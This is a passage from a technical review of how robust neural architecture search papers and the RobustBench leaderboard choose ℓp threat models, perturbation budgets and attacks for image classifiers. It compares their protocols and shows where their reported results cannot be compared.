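Guo and colleagues trained the RobNets with PGD-7 at 8/255, following Mądry and colleagues. They say they focus on ℓ∞ attacks but give no reason. They searched only on CIFAR-10, then trained and tested the resulting designs on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with the same budget and step size.

Guo and colleagues halved the budget to 4/255 for ImageNet. Ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet can occupy hundreds of GPUs for several days, so they switched to "free" adversarial training, which needs less computation, and adopted its published settings, including the 4/255 budget.

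Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, introduced a search called RACL and kept the same recipe. They cite RobNet for their 20-step test attack. They justify the norm and budget as "consistent with adversarial literature", citing Mądry and colleagues and one other paper. Their MNIST budget of 76.5/255 equals 0.3, the budget Mądry and colleagues used for that data set.

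Dong and colleagues also seem to have reused RobNet's results. Both papers report the same clean, FGSM and 20-step PGD figures, to two decimals, for the adversarially trained ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and RobNet-small. Separate training runs would almost never match so exactly. Reusing results is common and takes little work, and it gives researchers a strong practical reason to keep the old threat model. Anyone who changes the norm or the budget has to attack every rival network again, and may have to retrain them all.

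Devaguptapu and colleagues adopted the test settings but not the adversarial training, because they wanted to measure what the architecture contributes by itself. They gave hand-designed and searched networks standard training only, then attacked them with ten PGD steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. They call these choices "standard and widely used in the community". They also used 8/255 on ImageNet, so their ImageNet figures use a different threat model from RobNet's.

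### Bounds in place of attacks

Some searches optimise a quantity that limits how far a perturbation can move the output, without attacking any candidate architecture. This quantity may require a different norm from the one used in the final test.

RACL uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. It belongs to the family of searches that began with DARTS, which give every candidate operation on every edge a weight and learn the weights by gradient descent. Let α be the weight of an operation, β the weight of an incoming edge and λₒ the Lipschitz constant of operation o. Dong and colleagues bound the constant of the whole network by

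λ ≤ C · ∏ over cells ∏ over nodes [ Σ over edges β · ( Σ over operations α λₒ ) ]

where C covers the classifier and the loss. The zero operation has λₒ = 0, and a skip connection has λₒ = 1. For a convolution they use the spectral norm of its weights, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input's Euclidean length. They treat α and β as random, with log-normal distributions, and require the bound to stay below a target with a chosen probability, 0.9 in the main experiment.

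The spectral norm makes this an ℓ2 bound, while the test uses ℓ∞. Dong and colleagues say only that ℓ∞ robustness "can be also achieved", and cite earlier work. That is true in a weak sense, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74, so the loss can rise by at most 1.74λ. But a search has to rank candidates, and rankings can reverse between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Whether RACL's constraint helps under ℓ∞ therefore has to be judged from its test results.

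Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, built two such measures. One composes certified bounds for the individual operations into a lower bound for the whole network. The other starts from the first-order rule and penalises the average dual norm of the rows of the Jacobian:

robustness score = −δ · average of ‖Jₖ‖q

Here Jₖ is the gradient of the k-th output and δ is the budget. The attacker's norm determines q, so a search with this measure has to specify one. The choice of budget hardly matters, because δ multiplies every candidate's score by the same number, and the search then multiplies the score again by a trade-off constant that the researchers set by hand. Hosseini and colleagues proposed this measure because gradients of the certified bound take a long time to compute in a large search space.

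Their final networks had average certified ℓ∞ bounds of about 0.0049 (1.2/255) on CIFAR-10. These bounds are roughly double RobNet-large's but less than a sixth of the 8/255 that the PGD test allows, so the claim of robustness at 8/255 is supported only by attack results.

AdvRush, a related 2021 search by Mok and colleagues, favours candidates whose loss changes smoothly around each input, according to *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024), on the premise that this smoothness reflects robustness whatever the training method. Other recent searches put accuracy under attack directly into the objective. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists MORAS, which trades clean accuracy against robustness to several attacks, and TAM-NAS, which also optimises model size. Robustness to several attacks may cover only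 one threat model, as with FGSM and PGD at the same ε.

### A weak attack chosen on purpose

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, evolved convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, focusing on ℓ∞ perturbations. They gave candidates standard training because, they argued, adversarial training during a search hides how much the architecture contributes. Two earlier evolutionary searches, R-NAS and RoCo-NAS, had saved computation by using adversarial examples generated in advance. Valentim and colleagues considered this an inadequate substitute for attacking each candidate, and chose FGSM for their attacks.

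Valentim and colleagues used FGSM partly to save compute, since every candidate already needs its own training run. They also expected a stronger attack to push every candidate's score close to zero, because none has had adversarial training, and evolution could then no longer select the better ones. They acknowledge that FGSM may make the candidates look more robust than they are.

A smaller ε with a stronger attack would also have kept the scores above zero, and would have measured something closer to exact robust accuracy. FGSM at a larger budget may favour designs that resist only single-step attacks. Devaguptapu and colleagues found that the searched network NSGA-Net scored 66.08% under FGSM, compared with 52.43% for ResNet-18, but under ten-step PGD it scored 11.10%, compared with 24.27%. A search that used FGSM accuracy as its fitness would therefore have picked NSGA-Net, the less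 robust of the two under PGD. Valentim and colleagues reduced this risk for their final network by training it adversarially and testing it with AutoAttack, the attack RobustBench uses, but the risk remains for the candidates that the search discarded.

### The protocols side by side

C&W in the table is an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which Hosseini and colleagues use for ℓ2. MIM is an iterative attack with momentum, and F-FGSM is a variant of FGSM.

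| Work | Data | Norm and budget | Robustness measure in the search | Training attack | Test attack | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotyan and Vargas, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 and ℓ∞, thresholds 1, 3, 5, 10 | 2,812 stored examples | None | The stored examples | Norms test different kinds of robustness; cost |
| Guo and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD | PGD-7 | On CIFAR-10: FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100, others | None for the norm |
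| Guo and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Design reused from CIFAR-10 | "Free" adversarial training | PGD, 10 to 100 steps | Settings of a cheaper method |
| Dong and colleagues (RACL), 2020 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST | ℓ∞, 8/255 (MNIST 0.3) | ℓ2 Lipschitz bound | PGD-7 on CIFAR | On CIFAR-10: FGSM, MIM, PGD-20 | Earlier literature |
| Hosseini and colleagues (DSRNA), 2020 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 for PGD and 2/255 for FGSM; ℓ2 for C&W | Certified or Jacobian bound | None described | PGD, FGSM, C&W | Resistance to several types of attack |
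| Devaguptapu and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers-102, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | None; existing designs | None | FGSM, F-FGSM, PGD-10, APGD | Standard in the community |
| Valentim and colleagues (NERO-Net), 2026 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | FGSM | None in the search, adversarial training afterwards | FGSM, AutoAttack, an ℓ2 test | For FGSM: cost, and telling candidates apart |

### Four kinds of reason

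Only a few of these reasons concern what the threat model means. Kotyan and Vargas argue from the different shapes of ℓ0 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Hosseini and colleagues add an ℓ2 attack because, in their tests, networks found by earlier searches resisted only some types of attack. Devaguptapu and colleagues prefer the white-box setting because it is stronger and more closely related to the network's structure. The five papers from 2019 and 2020 describe adversarial changes in general terms as small or imperceptible, but none derives its budget from what a person would notice in an image or what a real attacker could do.

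RACL and the study by Devaguptapu and colleagues both give comparison with earlier work as the reason for their choice. This is reasonable, because a new result at an unusual budget is hard to relate to existing results. But it can't show that the budget was a good choice to begin with, and each paper that cites the convention makes it look better established without adding evidence for it.

The need to limit computation explains the stored examples, the use of FGSM in NERO-Net, the Jacobian measure in DSRNA, and the perturbation budget of 4/255 for RobNet on ImageNet. It mostly changed the attack or the search measure, but in the ImageNet case it also changed the perturbation budget.

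Like the remaining papers, RobNet states a norm and a budget for its main experiments without giving a reason. The omission matters because later authors cite RobNet for their own settings.

A methods section doesn't always record why researchers made a choice. Guo and colleagues may have considered ℓ2 and rejected it for good reasons they left out. "Standard" may reflect a considered view, the default in the available software, or what researchers thought reviewers would expect. The copied baselines suggest that convenience played a part, but this is inferred from matching decimals, and no paper lists convenience as a reason.

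### What a shared 8/255 leaves unmatched

*HERCULES*, a survey of architecture search (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), defines robust accuracy as accuracy under a perturbation Δ, which each study specifies for itself. Some placeholder is unavoidable because the survey's notion of robustness includes hardware noise as well as adversarial changes. Studies that use this definition therefore share only the form of the measure. Even when two studies specify the same Δ, their results may not be comparable.

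Results reported under the same attack name may use different budgets. Hosseini and colleagues tested PGD at 8/255 but FGSM at 2/255. Their table lists RobNet-free at 58.38% under FGSM, the same figure that Guo and colleagues measured at 8/255. It lists Hosseini and colleagues' own best network at 69.88%. If the stated budgets are correct, the two results come from budgets that differ by a factor of four, and the 11.5-point lead is weak evidence about the architectures. Rounding produces smaller mismatches. Guo and colleagues give the step size as "2/255 (0.01)", although 2/255 is 0.0078, and some of the papers write 8/255 as 0.03, which is 7.65/255.

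Changing the number of attack steps can reverse a ranking even when one paper trains every network the same way. In RACL's table of adversarially trained networks, AmoebaNet (a design found by evolution) beats RobNet-small by 56.40% to 53.93% under single-step FGSM but loses by 39.47% to 48.32% under 20-step PGD. RACL scores 53.29% with ten steps and 49.34% with twenty. In a separate comparison with other defences, Dong and colleagues list it at 53.3%, ahead of TRADES at 51.0%. RACL leads only on its ten-step figure, so the comparison is fair only if TRADES faced the same attack.

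Network size is harder to match because different searches produce networks of different sizes. Guo and colleagues enlarged RobNet-large from 6.89 to 33.42 million parameters without changing the cell design. Clean accuracy rose from 78.57% to 85.69%, but accuracy under 100-step PGD rose only from 49.24% to 50.26%. Dong and colleagues compared RACL, which has 3.6 million parameters, only with RobNets they considered similar in size. These included RobNet-medium, which has 5.66 million parameters. It scored 0.21 points below RACL under 20-step PGD, a gap too small to distinguish from variation between training runs. They left out RobNet-free, which is slightly smaller than RobNet-medium and had scored 52.74%, 3.4 points more than RACL. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* controls size more carefully by adjusting the number of cells and channels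 in the AdvRush and RACL networks to align their complexity.

Researchers also calculate robust accuracy differently. In their fitness function, Valentim and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as a share of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. A network that gets 90% of clean images right, and still gets 40% of those right after the attack, scores 40% by this definition but 36% by the usual one. On ImageNet, Devaguptapu and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the true class is among the network's top five. Their ResNet-18 scores 2.41% under PGD and 21.65% under APGD, which is supposed to be the stronger attack, possibly because APGD made the top prediction wrong but left the true class among the next four.

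The training data should match too, since extra images can raise robustness regardless of the architecture. Hosseini and colleagues write that they trained on 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept the rest for validation, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, including 10,000 test images. They probably meant 50,000, and readers have to assume so to compare their results with RobNet's.

The training method makes the largest difference. The RobNets were adversarially trained, which lowered their clean accuracy to between 78% and 86%. Hosseini and colleagues describe training their final DSRNA networks for 600 epochs and mention no attack during training, and their clean accuracy of about 97.4% is typical of standard training. Yet they report 59.93% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255. RACL's design scored 1.93% after standard training, under a ten-step attack. Both searches draw on nearly the same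 set of operations, so the 58-point difference is hard to attribute to the architecture. The DSRNA result needs confirmation from a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

Two papers can report different results for the same design even when both use standard training and attacks with the same norm, budget and number of steps. Dong et al. and Devaguptapu et al. both gave the four designs below standard training and attacked them on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ at 8/255. All figures are percentages. PC-DARTS is a variant of DARTS that needs less computation.

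| Design | Clean, Dong | FGSM, Dong | PGD-10, Dong | Clean, Devaguptapu | FGSM, Devaguptapu | PGD-10, Devaguptapu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.94 | 50.16 | 0.00 | 93.48 | 52.43 | 24.27 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.77 | 61.53 | 0.11 | 94.76 | 50.94 | 24.06 |
| DARTS | 97.43 | 42.48 | 0.12 | 97.03 | 58.53 | 7.09 |
| PC-DARTS | 97.32 | 49.18 | 0.18 | 97.05 | 60.55 | 9.84 |

Devaguptapu and colleagues concluded that hand-designed networks withstand PGD much better than searched ones. Dong and colleagues' figures don't support this, since all four networks are at or near zero. Part of the gap may come from the PGD step size, which was 0.8/255 for Dong and colleagues and 2/255 for Devaguptapu and colleagues. But step size can't explain why the two hand-designed networks lead under FGSM in one study and the two searched networks lead in the other, because FGSM has no separate step size.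 The cause must lie in the trained weights or the software, for example in how each program scales the pixels or computes the gradient of a very confident network.

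## RobustBench and the budgets it fixed

RobustBench, a leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, removes some of the differences between papers by having one team attack every network with the same software. Its CIFAR-10 ranking at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 became the one researchers report most often, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021).

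### How a network gets its score

Researchers submit a network through a form in the project's code repository. They must supply the trained weights, which the maintainers will keep private on request, and a public paper describing the method. Submitters can run the benchmark themselves and claim a score, and the maintainers then run AutoAttack independently. A network can appear temporarily without its weights if its designers have run AutoAttack, but the maintainers mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

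Earlier projects had relied more on outside attackers. Two competitions at the NeurIPS conference, in 2017 and 2018, looked for the most robust networks but had fixed deadlines, so they couldn't include later defences. The site RobustML collected claims about defences and relied on volunteers to attack them, but according to Croce and colleagues, volunteers didn't do this often enough.

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so RobustBench still needs volunteers to look for lower figures using adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Anyone can submit a lower figure. The leaderboard therefore shows both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure anyone has obtained, in separate columns.

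RobustBench flags an entry as one where AutoAttack may be unreliable if Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. An attacker with less information shouldn't do better, so this suggests that the gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues based the rule on a defence whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%.

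The flag misses some overestimates. A WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, an operator added after adversarial training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest figure in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking, without raising the flag. An adaptive attack that replaced the operator's gradient with a smoother approximation lowered the score to 73.10%. RobustBench now lists the network second, behind a plain WideResNet-94-16 at 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack lowered a MeanSparse network's score from 44.78% to 42.25%, and RobustBench lists that network second too.

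These corrections are easy to miss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's networks with ordinary ones using the AutoAttack column, so a MeanSparse network comes first in all four rankings it covers. In the Model Zoo (RobustBench's collection of downloadable networks), MeanSparse ranks second in three of them and third on ImageNet by best known accuracy.

### Three kinds of network it excludes

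RobustBench excludes three kinds of network because no standard attack tests them reliably.

- Networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere. A network that first rounds every pixel value to a few levels is an example: a tiny change to the input usually changes nothing, so gradient attacks fail. Attacks that need no gradients still work but tend to be weaker.
- Networks with a random step in their prediction. The same image may get different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. The randomness also makes gradients noisy. Attackers can average over many runs, but this isn't always enough.
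- Networks that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Computing a gradient through all the steps of that optimisation is very difficult or extremely expensive, and attackers usually have to design a loss by hand.

Croce and colleagues argue that these kinds of defences often make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. They admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift them if reliable standard tests appear. Randomisation has legitimate uses, such as producing the certificates in randomized smoothing.

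Most searched architectures would pass all three rules, since they are ordinary convolutional networks. The rules could still matter, because a search that rewards accuracy under a gradient attack might favour designs whose gradients are unhelpful to the attack. If the search space contained rounding operations or unusual activation functions, the search could find a design that scores well because its gradients hinder the attack rather than because it is robust.

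### Where the budgets came from

RobustBench fixes the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the ℓ∞ budget at 4/255 for ImageNet. In practice, the ℓ2 budget matters only for CIFAR-10, because the Model Zoo has no ℓ2 ranking for CIFAR-100.

Croce and colleagues justify these numbers in one sentence. They used thresholds established in the literature, which earlier researchers had chosen so that every image within the budget should keep its true label. Their main text cites no measurement showing that people still see the original label, and no specific source for any of the three thresholds.

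The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget is the easiest to trace. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at 8/255 in 2017. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) cites their paper for a limit of 0.031 and calls budgets of about that size typical. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 was also in use before the leaderboard existed. RobNet adopted it in 2019 from a less compute-intensive method of adversarial training. The origin of 0.5 for ℓ2 is less clear. RobustBench's early ℓ2 ranking included networks from 2019, but a network's date doesn't show which budget its designers had in mind.

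Even the fixed budget wasn't the same for every entry. A late 2020 edition of RobustBench noted that six networks in the 8/255 ranking used 0.031, or about 7.9/255. One was TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, with 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy. If its accuracy fell evenly as the budget grew, it would lose about 4 points per grey level (1/255), and so nearly 0.4 points over the extra tenth of a level needed to reach 8/255. This crude estimate is larger than the 0.27 points that separated TRADES from a network two places below.

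### Testing a network for what it was trained to resist

Networks in the ℓ∞ ranking should have been trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, and those in the ℓ2 ranking to resist ℓ2 perturbations. Croce and colleagues adopted this rule partly in response to DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform that tested many attacks and defences together. They list three faults that Carlini had found in it: using average results instead of worst-case ones, testing outside the threat models used in training, and allowing excessively large perturbations.

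Carlini objects to averaging scores across attacks because a real attacker uses whichever attack works best. DEEPSEC highlighted one defence on CIFAR-10 because it had the highest average score, although earlier attacks had reduced its accuracy below that of Mądry and colleagues' method under every norm.

Averaging across threat models adds another problem. According to Carlini, a DEEPSEC score of 60% describes an attacker who picks ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time and ℓ0 5% of the time, then picks one of the available attacks at random. No attacker would do this. The weights also depend on how many attacks of each kind the platform includes, so adding one more ℓ2 attack could change the defences' ranking without any change to the defences themselves.

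Carlini also considers DEEPSEC's budgets too large to be meaningful. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual 0.031. In other tests it went up to 0.6, which lets an attacker turn an image plain grey and then add a faint version of a different one. On MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with 0.2, which is a sign of failed attacks.

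Carlini considers it unfair to test a defence against changes it never claimed to resist, as DEEPSEC did when it tested adversarial training designed for ℓ∞ against ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks. He doesn't rule out such tests, but asks researchers to state clearly when they go beyond a defence's original threat model. RobustBench is stricter and excludes networks trained for ℓ∞ from its ℓ2 ranking.

He also found errors that a better choice of threat model would not have fixed. DEEPSEC created its adversarial examples on undefended networks and replayed them against the defended ones, much as Kotyan and Vargas later did in their search. It also calculated the success rates of different attacks on different sets of images. One attack succeeded on about 52 of only 134 images, a rate of 39%. A stronger attack succeeded on 163 of 1,000 images, but looked weaker in the table because its rate was 16.3%.

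RobustBench's rule makes each ranking fair to its entries, but a design that appears in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 rankings has separately trained weights in each. Readers therefore can't tell from the rankings how a network trained for ℓ∞ would perform under ℓ2, which would matter to a user who doesn't know the attacker's norm.

Scores in the two rankings aren't on a common scale either. In the Model Zoo tables from Croce and colleagues, one training method from 2023 gives a WideResNet-70-16 a robust accuracy of 70.69% in the ℓ∞ ranking and 84.97% in the ℓ2 ranking. Clean accuracy is also higher in the ℓ2 ranking, at 95.54% against 93.25%. Bunzel finds the same pattern over all the CIFAR-10 entries. Compared with similar networks given standard training, clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points lower in the ℓ∞ ranking but only 3.5 points lower in the ℓ2 ranking. He attributes this to ℓ2 at 0.5 being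 the weaker threat, which is a reasonable description of the two budgets for these networks.

A fixed budget can also disadvantage defences that aim for something other than robustness at that budget. One Model Zoo network uses MMA training, which tries to make each image's margin as large as possible instead of fixing one size for all. It ranks last among the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under both ℓ∞ (41.44%) and ℓ2 (66.09%). The network is also relatively narrow, so the training method may not be the only reason.

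### Small ℓp changes and real attackers

The most basic objection to all these budgets is that real attackers have little reason to respect them. Someone who wants to get a banned photograph past an upload filter can crop it, rotate it, change its colours or paste a sticker on it. The attacker needs people to recognise the content, but not to mistake the altered photograph for the original, and so doesn't need to keep every pixel value within 8 of the original value. If this is right, researchers could keep raising scores at 8/255 without making any deployed system much harder to attack.

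Croce and colleagues acknowledge criticism of ℓp robustness, and reply that robustness to small ℓp perturbations is "necessary but not sufficient". They also warn that a good score doesn't guarantee that a network is safe to deploy.

ℓp robustness is necessary if robustness means resisting every change that leaves the true label intact. A network that fails at 8/255 then isn't robust, provided that changes within this budget preserve the label. But ℓp robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system whose attackers can only put stickers on road signs. Such attackers can't make a faint change across the whole image, and a network could resist them while scoring zero at 8/255.

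An example in RobustBench's software documentation shows that training a network to resist ℓp attacks can make it less reliable under other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, which is a corruption rather than an attack. The network with standard training classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while the three trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified only 22.0% to 38.8%. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training does help on average over a full set of such corruptions.

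Croce and colleagues also argue that ℓp robustness is worth studying because it has helped with transfer learning, interpretability, and resistance to some perturbations not used in training. These are good reasons to train ℓp-robust networks, but they don't justify treating a rank at 8/255 as a measure of security.

The original plans for the leaderboard included sparse changes, adversarial patches and several norms at once. In May 2026, the Model Zoo still covered only ℓ∞, ℓ2 and common corruptions such as fog and blur.

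### What the rankings can show about architectures

The leaderboard compares dozens of networks under one attack and one budget, but its rankings are only observational evidence about architecture. Nobody assigned training methods to architectures at random. Each team chose its own design, training data, method and network size, and submitted a result it considered strong. Differences in data, method and size can easily hide the effect of the architecture.

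The table compares pairs of CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, using figures from Croce and colleagues and the late-2020 edition of RobustBench. In names such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth and the second is the width. Robust accuracies are percentages.

| What mainly differs | Lower-scoring network | Higher-scoring network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | WideResNet-70-16, no extra data: 57.14 | WideResNet-70-16, extra data: 65.87 | 8.73 |
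| Training method | WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues: 44.04 | WideResNet-34-10, a 2020 method: 56.17 | 12.13 |
| Network size | PreActResNet-18, generated images: 58.50 | WideResNet-70-16, generated images: 66.10 | 7.60 |
| Details of the architecture | WideResNet-70-16: 70.69 | RaWideResNet-70-16: 71.07 | 0.38 |

Both networks in the first row come from one paper, as do both in the third. Neither network in the second row used extra data. The last row is close to the comparison a study of architecture needs. RaWideResNet is a WideResNet with a revised design, and both networks trained on 50 million synthetic images, according to a 2024 copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website. Their results differ by 38 of 10,000 test images, which is hard to distinguish from chance with one training run each.

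Combining these effects can produce a misleading ranking of architectures. The PreActResNet-18 trained on generated images scores 58.50%, while the WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data scores 57.14%. When both are trained on generated images, the PreActResNet-18 trails by 7.6 points, so its lead in the first comparison is not evidence that the smaller architecture is more robust.

The leaderboard has a column for extra data, but filtering by it doesn't exclude every network trained on images beyond CIFAR-10's own. Bunzel counts 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entries as using extra data. The first-place network isn't marked as using any, although RobustBench notes that it trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of training photographs in CIFAR-10. The column probably covers outside photographs but not images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

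Popular designs also get more attempts. The Model Zoo has fifteen adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks in this ranking, with robust accuracies from 54.92% to 67.73%. A new architecture with a single entry is compared with the best of those fifteen, so it would probably look worse even if the two designs were equally good.

*VanillaBench* illustrates how hard it is to find proper controls. Bunzel covers 98 ℓ∞ and 20 ℓ2 networks on CIFAR-10, 38 on CIFAR-100 and 30 on ImageNet. For each, he looked for the clean accuracy of the same architecture after standard training. He found a direct match for all 30 ImageNet networks but only 60 of the 156 CIFAR networks. For most of the rest he used a related design, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of WideResNet-70-16. A wrong baseline can badly distort the comparison. One robust ResNet-18 appeared to beat its baseline by 21 points until Bunzel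 corrected the baseline to 93.02%.

Bunzel holds the architecture fixed and asks how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Even a perfect set of matches would therefore not show which architecture is more robust. To learn that, researchers have to compare different architectures under the same training.

The leaderboard's best evidence on the effect of architecture comes from papers that trained several architectures themselves. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* contributed convolutional ConvNeXt networks and vision transformers (ViT), all with similarly modified first layers. In the Model Zoo tables of Croce and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B has a robust accuracy of 56.14% at 4/255, compared with 54.66% for ViT-B, and the smaller ConvNeXt-T has 49.46%, compared with 48.08% for ViT-S. Going from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-L adds 8.2 points. Size therefore matters much more than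 the choice between the two families in this set of networks, and ConvNeXt's advantage of about 1.4 points could still depend on the training method.

### Searched designs on the leaderboard

No architecture name in the Model Zoo tables indicates a searched design. Of the 75 adversarially trained networks in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table, 72 build on ResNet or WideResNet, and the other three are transformers. The closest to searched designs are RaWideResNet-70-16, WideResNet-A4 and WideResNet-34-R, which come from papers on how to design robust residual networks.

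The full leaderboard is somewhat larger than the Model Zoo, with 98 adversarially trained networks in Bunzel's count. Twenty entries in RobustBench's late 2020 edition are missing from the Model Zoo, and all are ResNets or WideResNets except for one DenseNet. If they are still on the leaderboard, only about three of the networks outside the Model Zoo could be searched designs. New entries have also become rare, as Bunzel found none more recent than 2024.

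The absence has several possible explanations. Submission is voluntary and requires trained weights. Search papers also usually compare small networks under one modest training method, which helps isolate the effect of architecture but is unlikely to produce a top-ranked model. RobNet-free scored 52.57% under 100-step PGD, so it would enter the Model Zoo table in 66th place even if AutoAttack found no further adversarial examples. Most of the networks above it are larger, trained on more images or used later methods, so its rank would be weak evidence of whether the search had found a good design.

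## Exhaustive tests of one search space

Two datasets give scores for all 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201, using only ℓ∞ budgets. They avoid the leaderboard's main weakness as evidence about architecture, because no team chose which designs to enter and every network within a dataset had the same training. The networks had standard training in one dataset and adversarial training at 8/255 in the other. The datasets largely agree on which architectures do well under FGSM at 8/255, but only weakly under PGD at the same budget.

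### Four attacks after standard training

Jung and colleagues attacked the networks that Dong and Yang had trained. They used FGSM, PGD, the cross-entropy version of APGD, and Square Attack at budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255, and also tested the networks on a set of common corruptions.

Architectures with the same number of parameters had mean adversarial accuracies from about 20% to 41%, a spread that size can't explain. Of the five operations available in a NAS-Bench-201 cell, only the two convolutions have weights, and each has the same number of weights on every edge. A 3×3 convolution has about nine times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution, and a cell has only six edges, so two networks of equal size must contain the same number of each. They differ only in where the convolutions are and in whether each remaining edge is a skip connection, a pooling operation or absent. Of the 15,625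 encodings, 1,215 have exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, so they are all the same size.

Part of the spread may reflect clean accuracy, since an architecture that learns the task badly will also do badly under attack. The mean also hides how accuracy changes with the attack budget. A network that scores 50% at 1/255 and 0% at 4/255 has the same mean over those two budgets as one that scores 30% and 20%. The architectures barely differ at budgets where nearly every network scores close to zero, so most of the spread in the mean must come from the small budgets and the weaker attacks.

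Jung and colleagues also used their dataset to run searches, looking up each candidate's score instead of computing it. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, they ran a local search guided by FGSM accuracy. Local search starts from a random network, scores the networks that differ from it on one edge, and moves to a better one. The networks it found averaged 48.27% accuracy under PGD and 23.18% under APGD.

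The networks, norm and budget are the same in both figures, so the 25-point gap comes from the attacks. This PGD targets only the least likely class, although any wrong class would count as a success. That probably makes it much weaker than APGD, which only tries to raise the loss on the correct class. Nearly half the test images appear safe from a change of one grey level under PGD, but the APGD result shows that fewer than a quarter are. A comparison of architectures at 1/255 can therefore be badly misleading even when everyone agrees on the threat model.

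### The same architectures after adversarial training

Papers on robust architecture search usually adversarially train the chosen design before testing it, so a dataset of networks with standard training doesn't contain the numbers those papers report. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) filled this gap with NAS-RobBench-201 in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*. They trained all 6,466 architectures for 50 epochs with PGD-7 at 8/255.

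The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, a set of 16×16 images from 120 ImageNet classes. Repeating each run with three random seeds produced about 58,000 trained networks. One seed on one dataset took 34 hours on 350 GPUs, so the whole set of experiments took about 107,000 GPU-hours, or a little under two GPU-hours per network.

They measured each network's accuracy on clean inputs, under FGSM and 20-step PGD at budgets of 3/255 and 8/255, and under AutoAttack at 8/255. The PGD step size was an eighth of the budget. The attacks at 3/255 are weaker than the one the networks had trained against.

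Architecture still matters after adversarial training. Wu and colleagues report FGSM accuracies from about 40% to 70% on CIFAR-10. That range must refer to a perturbation size of 3/255, because their best architecture scores 69.8% at that size but only 53.7% at 8/255. The ten best CIFAR-10 architectures are very similar, with a 3×3 convolution on most edges and usually a skip connection on the fourth. Rankings on the three image sets agree closely, which suggests that researchers could search on a small data set and transfer the result, at least when the threat model stays the same.

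Wu and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare their CIFAR-10 results with those of Jung and colleagues. The table gives each measure's correlation with two others. All attacks use a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Measure | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training | Correlation with clean accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, adversarial training | 0.985 | 0.977 |
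| FGSM, adversarial training | 0.998 | 0.974 |
| PGD, adversarial training | 1 | 0.970 |
| Clean, standard training | 0.970 | 1 |
| FGSM, standard training | 0.937 | 0.891 |
| PGD, standard training | 0.382 | 0.322 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that an architecture chosen from the older dataset may not be robust after adversarial training. More specifically, the table shows that if a researcher has only networks with standard training, their clean accuracy is a better predictor of which architectures will resist PGD after adversarial training than their robustness at 8/255. Clean accuracy is the best of the three available predictors, at 0.970, followed by FGSM accuracy at 0.937, with PGD accuracy far behind.

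NERO-Net uses FGSM on candidates with standard training. Valentim and colleagues expected a stronger attack to leave too little to select on, and the weak result for PGD in these figures fits that expectation. But clean accuracy does slightly better than FGSM here. If the same holds in NERO-Net's different search space, the FGSM attacks during the search may have added little information about how the networks would rank after adversarial training.

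### Why the two PGD rankings disagree

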